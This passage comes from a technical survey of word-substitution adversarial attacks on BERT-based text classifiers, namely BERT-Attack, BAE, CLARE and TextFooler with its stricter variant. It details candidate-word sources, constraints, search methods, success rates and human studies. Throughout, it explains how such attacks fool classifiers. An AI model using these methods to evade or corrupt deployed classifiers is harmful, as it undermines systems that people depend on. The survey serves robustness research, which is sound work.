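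BERT-Attack is fast because it makes fewer queries and doesn't run a sentence encoder during the search. It took 16.0 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler and 2,582 for the genetic attack. The version in the TextAttack library, however, carries a warning that it is "super slow", and its documentation now gives a default K of 8 to limit the running time. The OpenAttack library uses 36. Results for "BERT-Attack" in later papers may therefore come from a weaker attack than the original.

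### Human judgments of BERT-Attack

Three annotators labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, and each text received the majority label. The annotators also rated meaning and grammar from 1 to 5.

| | Label accuracy | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 0.91 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| IMDB, altered | 0.85 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| MultiNLI, original | 0.90 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
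| MultiNLI, altered | 0.70 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

With 100 texts, the drop on IMDB could be due to chance, but the drop on MultiNLI is too large for that. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the MultiNLI drop to the many words that premises and hypotheses share, because changing one of these makes the pair harder to judge. A simpler explanation is that many swaps changed the correct answer, in which case the victim model may have been right to change its prediction.

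One of the paper's examples is doubtful. The premise is "Some rooms have balconies", and the hypothesis is that all of the rooms have them. The dataset labels the pair a contradiction, presumably because "some" suggests "not all". BERT-Attack changed "Some" to "Many", and the victim model's prediction switched to neutral. But "many" is not a synonym of "some", and neutral is a defensible answer, since all of the rooms could still have balconies if many do.

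The film-review examples are better. Replacing "story" with "plot" flipped a negative prediction without changing the meaning. In a favourable review, "highly recommend" became "inordinately recommend", which is odd but still praise. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the candidate substitutes can be antonyms or unrelated words.

### BAE: replacing and inserting

BAE, which appeared in the same month as BERT-Attack, masks the word it replaces. It ranks words by the effect of deleting them, much as TextFooler does, then masks the most important word and takes BERT's 50 most probable predictions as candidates. For the next word, it runs BERT again on the edited text, so the new candidates fit the changes already made.

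Because BERT predicts substitutes without the original word as input, BAE depends heavily on its filters. It drops stop words, candidates with a different part of speech, and texts whose sentence-encoder similarity to the original is below 0.8. On sentiment tasks it also drops antonyms, which it identifies with counter-fitted vectors. When several candidates change the label, BAE, like TextFooler, chooses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.

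BAE can also insert a word by adding a hidden position beside an existing word and letting BERT fill it. The part-of-speech filter doesn't apply to insertions, since there is no original word to match. Garg and Ramakrishnan test four modes:

- BAE-R replaces the word.
- BAE-I inserts a new word to its left or right.
- BAE-R/I does one or the other.
- BAE-R+I replaces the word and then inserts another beside it.

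In one example, the original favourable review was "This film offers many delights and surprises." BAE-R produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", which is fainter praise. BAE-R+I produced "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which is more enthusiastic than the original. The victim model classified both altered reviews as negative.

These are BERT's accuracies in per cent. MPQA contains short phrases that express opinions, Subj contains objective and subjective sentences, and TREC contains questions of six types.

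| Data | No attack | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Yelp | 95.0 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| IMDB | 85.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 16.0 |
| MR | 85.3 | 30.7 | 44.1 | 32.1 | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| MPQA | 90.7 | 36.2 | 43.9 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Subj | 97.0 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
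| TREC | 97.6 | 42.8 | 37.2 | 32.2 | 23.6 | 20.2 |

When BAE could only replace words (BAE-R), it was weaker than TextFooler on six of the seven datasets. Its advantage against BERT came from insertion. On MR, 24.3% of the sentences withstood BAE-R but not BAE-R/I, which can also insert words.

BAE-R did better than TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons on the LSTM and the convolutional network. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT resists BAE-R because the victim started out as the same model that supplies the substitutes, so the substitutes barely change its internal representation of the text.

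The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB results each come from only 100 test texts, with average lengths of 10 to 18 words, so they can't be compared with BERT-Attack's results on full reviews. TextFooler was also less successful here than in its own paper, leaving BERT with 30.7% accuracy on MR instead of 11.5%. Its texts had an average similarity of 0.90 instead of 0.65, so Garg and Ramakrishnan probably ran it with a stricter threshold.

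BAE's similarity filter was loose on short texts. TextAttack quotes an email from one of BAE's authors saying that BAE kept TextFooler's 15-word window and its comparison with the latest version of the text. For texts shorter than the window, the threshold fell to 0.1, which almost any substitution passes. The average text is shorter than 15 words in four of the seven datasets.

On longer texts the filter was very strict, allowing the two vectors to be at most about 11 degrees apart, because BAE inherited the missing division by π from TextFooler's code. TextAttack converts the threshold to 0.936 but applies it as a cosine, which allows about 21 degrees. TextAttack's version of BAE also implements only replacement.

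In the human study, three annotators judged the sentiment of texts from three datasets. They were right on 90% to 96% of the originals, 84% to 85% of the BAE-R texts and 79% to 83% of the TextFooler texts. They were right on 79% to 84% of the BAE-R+I texts, a lower share than for BAE-R on every dataset, even though the BAE-R+I texts had higher sentence-encoder similarity to the originals. Garg and Ramakrishnan take this as evidence against relying on the encoder to measure meaning.

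### CLARE: three kinds of edit compete

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLARE, which can replace or insert words and adds a third operation, merging two neighbouring words into one. CLARE can insert words anywhere in the text, whereas BAE inserts them only next to words it has ranked as important.

Each operation hides a position and fills it with a word z that meets two conditions:

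p(z | the text with the position hidden) > k and sim(new text, original) > ℓ.

Here p is the masked language model's probability and sim is the sentence-encoder similarity. From the words that pass, CLARE chooses the one that most lowers the victim's probability for the correct label. The masked language model is a distilled version of RoBERTa, which means it is a smaller network that imitates RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT.

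TextAttack's version of CLARE has no antonym filter. It sets ℓ to 0.7 and k to 0.0005 for replacements, so a word can pass even if the model gives it a probability of one in 2,000.

Suppose that a news item about the government's "cybersecurity chief" belongs to science and technology, and that the victim gives this label a probability of 0.80. The words below come from the candidate lists in the paper, and the probabilities are invented:

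| Operation at "cybersecurity" | Result | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | security chief | 0.58 |
| Insert | cybersecurity intelligence chief | 0.66 |
| Merge | chief | 0.41 |

The merge is the best edit at this position, so CLARE discards the other two. It finds the best edit for every other position in the same way, always working from the original text. It then applies these edits one at a time, starting with the most damaging, until the label changes or it reaches a limit. Allowing only one edit per position prevents a chain such as "New York" to "Seattle" to "Boston". TextFooler couldn't attack "cybersecurity" because the word isn't in its vocabulary.

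CLARE thus uses the substitutes to choose where to edit, as PWWS does, whereas BERT-Attack and BAE rank the words before generating substitutes. This difference probably explains why CLARE, even when it could only replace words, had a slightly higher success rate than BERT-Attack on AG News (66.7% compared with 63.4%).

The drawback is the number of queries. If ten candidates per operation pass the two conditions at each position, a 46-word news item takes 920 queries for replacements and insertions alone, before the first edit. Li, Zhang and colleagues report running speed but not query counts.

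### CLARE's results and what the language model contributes

The victim model was again BERT, and the test texts had at most 100 words. For the variant "TextFooler + LM", Li, Zhang and colleagues added a language model to reject substitutes that don't fit the context.

| Data | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler | 77.0 | 16.6 | 163 | 0.70 |
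| Yelp | TextFooler + LM | 34.0 | 17.4 | 90 | 0.73 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 71.8 | 10.7 | 91 | 0.72 |
| Yelp | CLARE | 79.7 | 10.3 | 84 | 0.78 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 56.1 | 23.3 | 331 | 0.69 |
| AG News | TextFooler + LM | 23.1 | 21.9 | 145 | 0.74 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 63.4 | 7.9 | 91 | 0.71 |
| AG News | CLARE | 79.1 | 6.1 | 86 | 0.76 |

A variant of TextFooler gives the most direct evidence of what a masked language model adds. It required substitutes from a fixed list to fit the context, which cut the success rate by more than half because few of them did. A masked language model supplies many words that fit, so the attack can keep the text fluent and still find a substitute that fools the classifier.

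Requiring substitutes to fit the context lowers the attack's success rate, however. When Li, Zhang and colleagues dropped the probability condition and drew 200 random words for each position instead, CLARE's success rate on AG News rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but the perplexity nearly doubled to 163 and the similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

Combining the operations also helped. Used alone, insertion succeeded on 68.1% of the news items, replacement on 66.7% and merging on 47.2%. Li, Zhang and colleagues allowed merging only within noun phrases, which partly explains its low rate. The choice of language model mattered less. With BERT instead of distilled RoBERTa, CLARE succeeded 78.4% of the time but changed 8.3% of the words instead of 6.1%, which fits the suggestion that BERT is a poor source of substitutes for attacks on BERT itself.

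TextFooler and BERT-Attack both did much worse on AG News in the CLARE experiments than in their own papers, where the reported accuracies correspond to success rates of 87% and 89%. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave all the attacks the same similarity filter. They also left the punctuation in the texts, after finding that a victim model is easier to fool without it.

### Human preference for CLARE over TextFooler

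Li, Zhang and colleagues took 300 news items on which CLARE and TextFooler had both succeeded and showed each original and its two altered versions to five crowdworkers. The workers found CLARE's text closer in meaning in 56.1% of the responses and TextFooler's in 15.8%, with the rest neutral. They preferred CLARE for fluency and grammar in 42.5% of the responses and TextFooler in 8.9%.

The workers also assigned the texts to categories, and chose the correct one for 68.0% of CLARE's texts, 70.1% of TextFooler's and 71% of the originals. Because their accuracy was low even on the originals, this test could hardly have detected a change of topic.

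The instructions told the workers to ignore differences in names and numbers, which favoured an attack that alters facts. In one baseball report, CLARE changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT" and changed nothing else. TextFooler's version was much worse, changing "Thursday night" to "Thursday blackness".

Some of CLARE's insertions preserve the reviewer's opinion. A favourable review said the broth "doesn't just taste like hot water", and CLARE inserted "bland" after "taste". The sentence is still praise, but the victim model classified the review as negative. Other insertions change the events described. In an entailment pair about a failed spell, "nothing happened" became "nothing unexpected happened", which could also describe a spell that worked.

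### The three attacks compared

| | BERT-Attack | BAE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking when it looks for substitutes | None, the word stays visible | Hides the word or a new position beside it | Hides a word, a new position or a pair of words |
| Text the model reads | The original, once | The current version, before each edit | The original, for each possible edit |
| Operations | Replace | Replace, insert | Replace, insert, merge |
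| Order of edits | Importance of the word | Importance of the word | Damage done by the edit |
| Filter against antonyms | On sentiment tasks | On sentiment tasks | None |
| Other filters | Stop words, similarity of the finished text | Stop words, part of speech, similarity at each step | Minimum probability, similarity |
| Access | Score-based | Score-based | Score-based |

The filters have a large effect on the success rate. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran TextAttack's versions of BERT-Attack and BAE-R on the same BERT classifiers. BERT-Attack succeeded on 79.4% of the AG News items and BAE on 14.3%. Both take about 50 candidates from the same kind of model, but BAE's similarity threshold was 0.936, compared with 0.2 for BERT-Attack.

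### Whether readers still see the same sentiment

Antonyms are most harmful in sentiment classification, where one can reverse the correct label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy showed film and business reviews to 378 people and asked whether each was positive or negative. The readers saw the altered texts without the originals. They gave the correct label to 88.8% of unaltered texts, 85.9% of TextFooler's and 71.1% of BERT-Attack's. For BAE and CLARE, which both hide the original word from the language model, the figure was 55.4% for each attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

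The study may exaggerate the problem for two reasons. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across different numbers of changed words, so heavily altered texts were probably more common in the sample than in the attacks' normal output. They also used TextAttack's versions of the attacks, and the constraints that the library lists for BERT-Attack and BAE don't include the antonym filters described in the papers. Garg and Ramakrishnan themselves refer readers to TextAttack for BAE's code. A later comparison, *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), found that BAE had replaced "fine" with "bad" in a film review.

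CLARE did much better in *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024), by Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues. Their annotators judged that 83% of CLARE's altered MR sentences kept the original label, compared with 69% for TextFooler, the opposite of the order Dyrmishi and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues counted only texts with a sentence-encoder similarity above 0.8, and two thirds of CLARE's successes on MR changed a single word. Their annotators also checked each text against its known label, which may be an easier test than one where readers choose the label themselves.

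Setting a minimum word similarity removes most of these successes. When Hauser and colleagues also required each substitute to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word in the counter-fitted vectors, BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News fell from 79% to 21%.

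## How the source of substitute words changes the result

An attack can only make swaps that its source of substitute words offers, so the source affects how often the attack succeeds and what kinds of mistakes it makes. Published lookups rarely cover every source for one word, so the table below uses two words. Zang and colleagues looked up "pie" in the sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped". In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked up "team" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight".

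| Candidate source | Substitutes for "pie" | Substitutes for "team" |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | none | squad |
| Counter-fitted vectors | tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake | squad, group, panel, machine, equipment, remit, chore and 23 more |
| HowNet | cheese, popcorn, ham, cream, break, cake, pizza, chocolate and 55 more | – |
| BERT, word hidden | – | group, company, sponsor, charity, helicopter, rocket and others |
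| BERT, word visible | – | group, crew, firm, committee, weekend, ballot and others |

WordNet offers few synonyms for a word, and often none. Attacks usually pool the synonyms for all of a word's senses, so the pool can include synonyms for the wrong sense. For example, the sense of "recommend" used in "I highly recommend it" has one synonym, "commend", but the pool also contains "urge" and "advocate", which belong to a different sense.

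Plain word vectors place opposites close together, and counter-fitting separates many of them. Mrkšić and colleagues found that "west" was among the nearest neighbours of "east" before counter-fitting but not after. Counter-fitting is less reliable for words that are related but not opposite. Of the eight pairs Mrkšić and colleagues list as false near-synonyms in the original vectors, it fixed four but not "groom" and "bride" or "dinner" and "breakfast".

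Counter-fitted vectors also produce some stranger substitutes. "Shoemaker" is probably on the list for "pie" because "cobbler" can mean a fruit dessert or a person who mends shoes, and each word has only one vector for all its senses. "Equipment" is probably on the list for "team" because the synonym pairs used in counter-fitting came from a collection in which English words count as paraphrases if they share a foreign translation, and Spanish "equipo" means both. When TextFooler attacked this news item, it replaced "team" with "remit", and the headline became "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

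Most of BERT's suggestions for replacing "team" fit a headline about private spaceflight, but many of them don't mean a team. BERT suggests "crew" only when the original word is left visible rather than masked, and it doesn't suggest "squad" in either case.

### Sememes and the matching rule

HowNet describes meanings with sememes, which are units of meaning too small to divide further. *OpenHowNet* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "man", which combines "human", "male" and "adult". "Boy" has "child" in place of "adult". Zhendong Dong and his son Qiang Dong designed HowNet in the 1990s and labelled each sense of each word with sememes. The January 2019 version uses 2,187 sememes to describe 229,767 senses and covers 104,025 English words.

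Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. They argue that words with the same sememes should have the same meaning, but sememes are often too broad for that. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between BabelNet and HowNet*, point out that "apple" and "banana" can have the same sememes. The fruit sense of "apple" has only one sememe, "fruit".

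The documentation for *OpenHowNet*, THUNLP's program for searching HowNet, gives "apple" and "pear" a similarity of 1.0. The computer sense of "apple" gets the same score with IBM, Dell and Sony. "Pie" has 63 substitutes, so its label is probably about as broad as "food". The rule also doesn't check which sense of a word the writer meant. "Break" is presumably on the list because it can mean a snack.

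How much this matters depends on the task. A review that praises a restaurant's apple tart is still favourable if the tart becomes a pear tart. But "a man is eating a pear" doesn't follow from the premise "a man is eating an apple".

### Three sources crossed with three searches

Zang and colleagues ran the greedy, genetic and particle-swarm searches with substitutes from three sources: WordNet, HowNet, and counter-fitted vectors with the genetic attack's language-model filter. HowNet supplied an average of 11 to 14 substitutes per word, depending on the dataset, and the other two each supplied just over 3. If a sentence has eight replaceable words and the attacker may change up to four, 3 substitutes per word allow about 7,500 altered texts, and 11 allow about 1.1 million.

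The table shows success rates against BERT in per cent. The last two columns give the perturbed-word rate and the perplexity on SST-2.

| Search | Candidate source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI | Words changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Counter-fitted | 62.5 | 56.2 | 42.4 | 9.2 | 276 |
| Greedy | WordNet | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 | 8.5 | 316 |
| Greedy | HowNet | 80.5 | 74.8 | 66.3 | 8.1 | 279 |
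| Genetic | Counter-fitted | 87.5 | 66.2 | 44.3 | 10.4 | 314 |
| Genetic | WordNet | 92.9 | 78.4 | 56.0 | 9.6 | 353 |
| Swarm | Counter-fitted | 93.6 | 74.4 | 53.1 | 11.6 | 344 |
| Swarm | WordNet | 96.2 | 80.9 | 62.6 | 9.2 | 338 |
| Swarm | HowNet | 98.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 | 8.2 | 290 |

The table leaves out the genetic search with HowNet because its published success rates are identical to those of the swarm search with counter-fitted vectors. The HowNet row is probably the wrong one, because it would put HowNet behind WordNet on SST-2 and SNLI, while the paper's text says HowNet did consistently better than the other sources.

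With the greedy search, switching from counter-fitted vectors to HowNet raised the success rate by 18 to 24 percentage points. The attack also changed slightly fewer words on SST-2, and the text was about as fluent. WordNet's success rate was between the other two, but its texts were the least fluent under this search. The number of substitutes can't fully explain the results, since WordNet and the counter-fitted vectors supplied about the same number. The language-model filter may account for the difference, because it rejects words that fit the context badly, and some of those would have fooled the classifier.

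The search method also affects the success rate. With HowNet's substitutes, replacing the greedy search with the swarm raised the success rate against BERT by 18 points on IMDB, 16 on SST-2 and 13 on SNLI. The share of words altered on SST-2 barely changed. Against the BiLSTM, the same switch added only 5, 6 and 3 points, whereas keeping the greedy search and replacing counter-fitted vectors with HowNet added 14, 19 and 23. Changing the source of substitutes thus helped more than changing the search when the target was the BiLSTM, and on SNLI this was true for both classifiers. A short hypothesis has few words to change, so a better search can't do much if none of them has a useful substitute.

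HowNet's advantage doesn't seem to come simply from extra words that change the sentiment. The best evidence is a comparison with the loosened genetic attack, which kept up to 10 counter-fitted candidates per word, close to HowNet's average of 11 on SST-2. Its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose to 83.5%, but human judges found that only 56.5% of its successful texts kept the original label. The swarm with HowNet succeeded more often, and 72.0% of its successful texts kept their label, a statistically significant difference. The two attacks also used different search methods, but the substitutes are the more likely cause. Zang and colleagues didn't run this human test on SNLI, where HowNet's broad labels are most likely to change the right answer.

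### How many swaps use real synonyms

Chiang and Lee used WordNet to sort the substitutes into five classes: synonyms for the correct sense of the original word, synonyms for a wrong sense, other forms of the same word (such as "recommends" for "recommend"), antonyms, and everything else. They used a program to predict the sense of each original word from its sentence.

They applied this to successful attacks on BERT using AG News items. The table gives the percentage of swapped words in each class. "Strict TextFooler" is a later version with much higher similarity thresholds and a grammar checker.

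| Attack | Candidate source | Right sense | Wrong sense | Other form | Antonym | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | 16.2 | 73.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted | 0.8 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 90.9 |
| BAE | BERT | 0.9 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 89.4 |
| Strict TextFooler | Counter-fitted | 4.3 | 9.6 | 43.2 | 0.0 | 42.9 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. For PWWS, the main text gives 20.2% right-sense and 75.4% wrong-sense synonyms out of the same total of 26,600 swaps, without an explanation for the discrepancy. By either count, most swaps used a synonym for the wrong sense. In one headline, the swaps changed "Wins Grant to Study" peptides to "profits yield to bailiwick" peptides. In another item, about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood, "blood" became "lineage".

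Chiang and Lee also looked at the candidates before any filtering. For each word that TextFooler had changed, they took the top 30 candidates from each source. The counter-fitted vectors supplied an average of 0.22 right-sense synonyms and 1.01 wrong-sense ones. BERT supplied 0.08 and 0.36 with the word hidden, and 0.14 and 0.58 with it visible. (The paper says that BERT-Attack hides the word and BAE leaves it visible, the reverse of what the papers on those attacks describe.)

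The audit is probably too harsh on the vectors and BERT. In Zang and colleagues' experiment, WordNet supplied only about three substitutes per word, so even a list of 30 that contained all of them would be about 90% "everything else". That class also includes reasonable substitutes, such as "group" and "crew" for "team". *Swords* (2021), a benchmark for finding words that fit a given sentence, notes that a thesaurus can miss good substitutes that aren't synonyms outside that context. The program that guesses senses will also have made mistakes, and some of WordNet's senses are so close that a synonym for the "wrong" one would fit just as well.

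But many of the unclassified swaps are bad substitutions. For example, TextFooler changed both the disease and the country when it turned "arthritis patients in Singapore" into "bursitis patients in Malaysia".

### Whether the constraints catch bad substitutes

Attackers rely on constraints to remove such words, so Chiang and Lee tested three of them.

The first was a minimum similarity between the vectors of the two words. They measured how well this similarity separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad substitute, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 for antonyms and at least 0.90 for random words, but only 0.63 for wrong-sense synonyms. For other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, because these tend to be closer to the original word than its synonyms. A stricter threshold therefore tends to remove right-sense synonyms before it removes swaps such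 as "market" to "marketed".

This test leaves out the largest class, candidates that are neither synonyms nor random words. In finished attacks, 90.9% of TextFooler's swaps fell into that class, even after its filters. Yoo and colleagues left out the word-similarity filter for substitutes from WordNet and HowNet because some of those words might have no vector.

Sentence-encoder similarity did worse. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per news item and compared the result with the original. Antonyms lowered the Universal Sentence Encoder's score about as much as synonyms did, and even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or higher. Attacks often set the similarity threshold at around 0.85 or lower. Two other encoders, trained on human ratings of sentence similarity, distinguished antonyms from synonyms better but still couldn't reliably distinguish right-sense synonyms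 from wrong-sense ones.

The third constraint was LanguageTool, the grammar checker in the strict version of TextFooler. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into a wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per item. It found none in an item that began "IBM to hires even more new workers". The similarity thresholds favour other forms of the same word, and LanguageTool misses many of the errors they cause, which explains why they made up 43.2% of the strict attack's swaps.

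### Candidate sources in recent attacks

Researchers still choose between the same sources. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) presents two versions of the A2T attack, one that takes substitute words from counter-fitted vectors and one that takes them from BERT.

Some recent attacks combine sources of substitute words. In *HQA-VLAttack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attack models that match images with captions, and change one word per caption. They use counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.4, and use BERT-Attack's method only if a word has no counter-fitted vector. They prefer the vectors because a masked language model can produce opposites, such as "hate" for "love". *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) instead pools BERT's predictions with WordNet synonyms to get more variety.

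Some recent attacks on text classifiers still use the older sources. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) takes its synonyms from WordNet and tests a masked language model as an alternative. *PivotAttack* (2026), a label-only attack, uses counter-fitted vectors and picks the candidate that keeps the sentence's vector closest to the original. Chiang and Lee's results suggest this comparison won't reliably select the right sense.

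## TextFooler rerun with stricter limits on meaning and grammar

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves a text's meaning and grammar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues tested that claim with human readers in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They then rebuilt the attack with limits based on the readers' judgments and called it TFAdjusted. This is the strict version of TextFooler that Chiang and Lee audited.

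### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Earlier studies had mostly asked people how similar the original and altered texts were. Morris and colleagues objected that people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. They showed Mechanical Turk workers the two texts side by side with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that an attack preserves meaning if the average rating is at least 4 ("agree").

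They took 100 successful attacks for each attack method and dataset and collected ten ratings for each. TextFooler averaged 3.28 overall (3.41 on IMDB, 3.05 on Yelp and 3.37 on MR). The genetic attack averaged 2.70, so readers tended to disagree that its changes preserved the meaning. In Jin and colleagues' study, TextFooler's MR texts scored 0.91 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

On average, only about five of the ten workers gave the most common answer, so the averages are more reliable than the verdict on any single text. Workers can also misunderstand a question about meaning. When Hauser and colleagues tried out a similar survey, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so the researchers added a note explaining that it wasn't enough for both words to fit the same context.

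### Grammar errors and suspicious readers

LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 32% of the genetic attack's. People rarely make some of these errors. Across 3,115 altered texts, plural words after "a" or "an", as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294, and wrong verb forms after "to", as in "want to knew", rose from 2 to 123. The true number of errors is probably higher, because in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who compared the two versions reported new errors in 40.6%.

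Morris and colleagues also asked workers to judge whether MR sentences were real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They recognised 57% of the sentences TextFooler had altered and wrongly suspected 18.6% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues found similar rates, with readers suspecting 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and 21.4% of the originals.

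Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that grammar errors don't make readers more suspicious, but they may have reversed the answers to their grammar question. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, and they seem to have counted "yes" as "has errors". This would explain why CLARE has the most errors of the nine attacks when readers see only its texts, but the fewest added errors when they also see the originals. If the answers were reversed, readers suspected 73.0% of the altered texts they thought ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they thought correct, as one would expect.

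### Choosing the new thresholds

To set the limit for single words, Morris and colleagues showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity in the counter-fitted vectors, compared each group's average answer, and chose a minimum of 0.9. This allows an angle of about 26 degrees between the two vectors, whereas TextFooler's minimum of 0.5 allows 60 degrees.

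They then kept the word-similarity threshold at 0.9 and ran the attack with sentence-similarity thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Workers rated 100 altered texts from each run, and at 0.98 they agreed on average that the meaning was the same. The sentence encoder was a version of BERT trained to rate similarity, not the Universal Sentence Encoder that TextFooler uses, so 0.98 is not directly comparable with TextFooler's threshold. TFAdjusted also uses LanguageTool to reject changes that introduce grammar errors.

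### The success rates that remained

The table shows success rates against BERT in per cent and the average ratings for preserved meaning.

| Data | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | – | – |

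TextFooler's rates for IMDB, Yelp and MR exactly match those calculated from Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so Morris and colleagues probably used those accuracies. In a later experiment in the same paper, TextFooler's success rate on MR is 91.1%. The difference is small compared with drops of 71 to 88 points.

Workers also found the altered texts harder to spot and were right only 58.8% of the time on MR. LanguageTool found no new errors in the texts, but this shows only that the attack avoided errors LanguageTool can detect. Chiang and Lee found that many of the remaining swaps replace a word with another form of itself. One changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and this alone flipped BERT's prediction. The review is just as hostile as before, so the classifier made a real mistake.

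Adding TFAdjusted's better examples to the training data didn't make BERT significantly more robust, and neither did adding TextFooler's. Morris and colleagues generated 825 altered texts with TFAdjusted and 7,382 with TextFooler from the 9,595 MR training sentences, then trained five models with each set added. Test accuracy rose slightly with TFAdjusted's examples and fell slightly with TextFooler's. Jin and colleagues had reported a gain in robustness, but Morris and colleagues suspect that Jin's group trained only one model on each set, since results varied a lot between training runs.

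### Which limit mattered most

Morris and colleagues removed one limit at a time and ran the attack again. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Limit removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Word similarity | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |

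(The paper gives 14.8% for MultiNLI in one table and 14.3% in another.)

The word-similarity limit had by far the largest effect. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of the IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold of 0.98 and the grammar check. One bad word barely changes the sentence vector of a long review, so the sentence threshold can miss it.

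Sentence encoders can also give high similarity scores to sentences with different meanings. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example in which the premise describes two bearded men sitting side by side. When the hypothesis was changed from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", the classifier correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction. But the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93, so an attack that relied on this score would have counted the changed answer as a success.

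Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example, because the text fools the similarity model rather than the classifier. To see how common such texts are, he attacked the similarity models directly, replacing at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score high. Ordinary synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often, and Morris concluded that most published examples may be real errors by the classifier. But the antonym attack doesn't produce small changes of fact or synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, both of which are much more common in actual attacks than antonyms.

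### Greedy and genetic search under the same limits

Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for the genetic attack, but TextFooler had looser limits. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both search methods against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences, first with TextFooler's limits and then with TFAdjusted's.

| Limits | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
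| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better under both sets of limits, but the difference under the strict ones is small enough to be due to chance. Morris and colleagues concluded that TextFooler's reported lead came from its looser limits, though the original comparison also used different victim models.

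The query counts suggest that BERT's predictions stayed the same on most sentences partly because the attack had so few substitutes to try. The greedy search uses about 20 queries to rank the words of an average MR sentence, which leaves about seven for testing substitutes. Another candidate source might supply more good substitutes.

### Judging each swap separately

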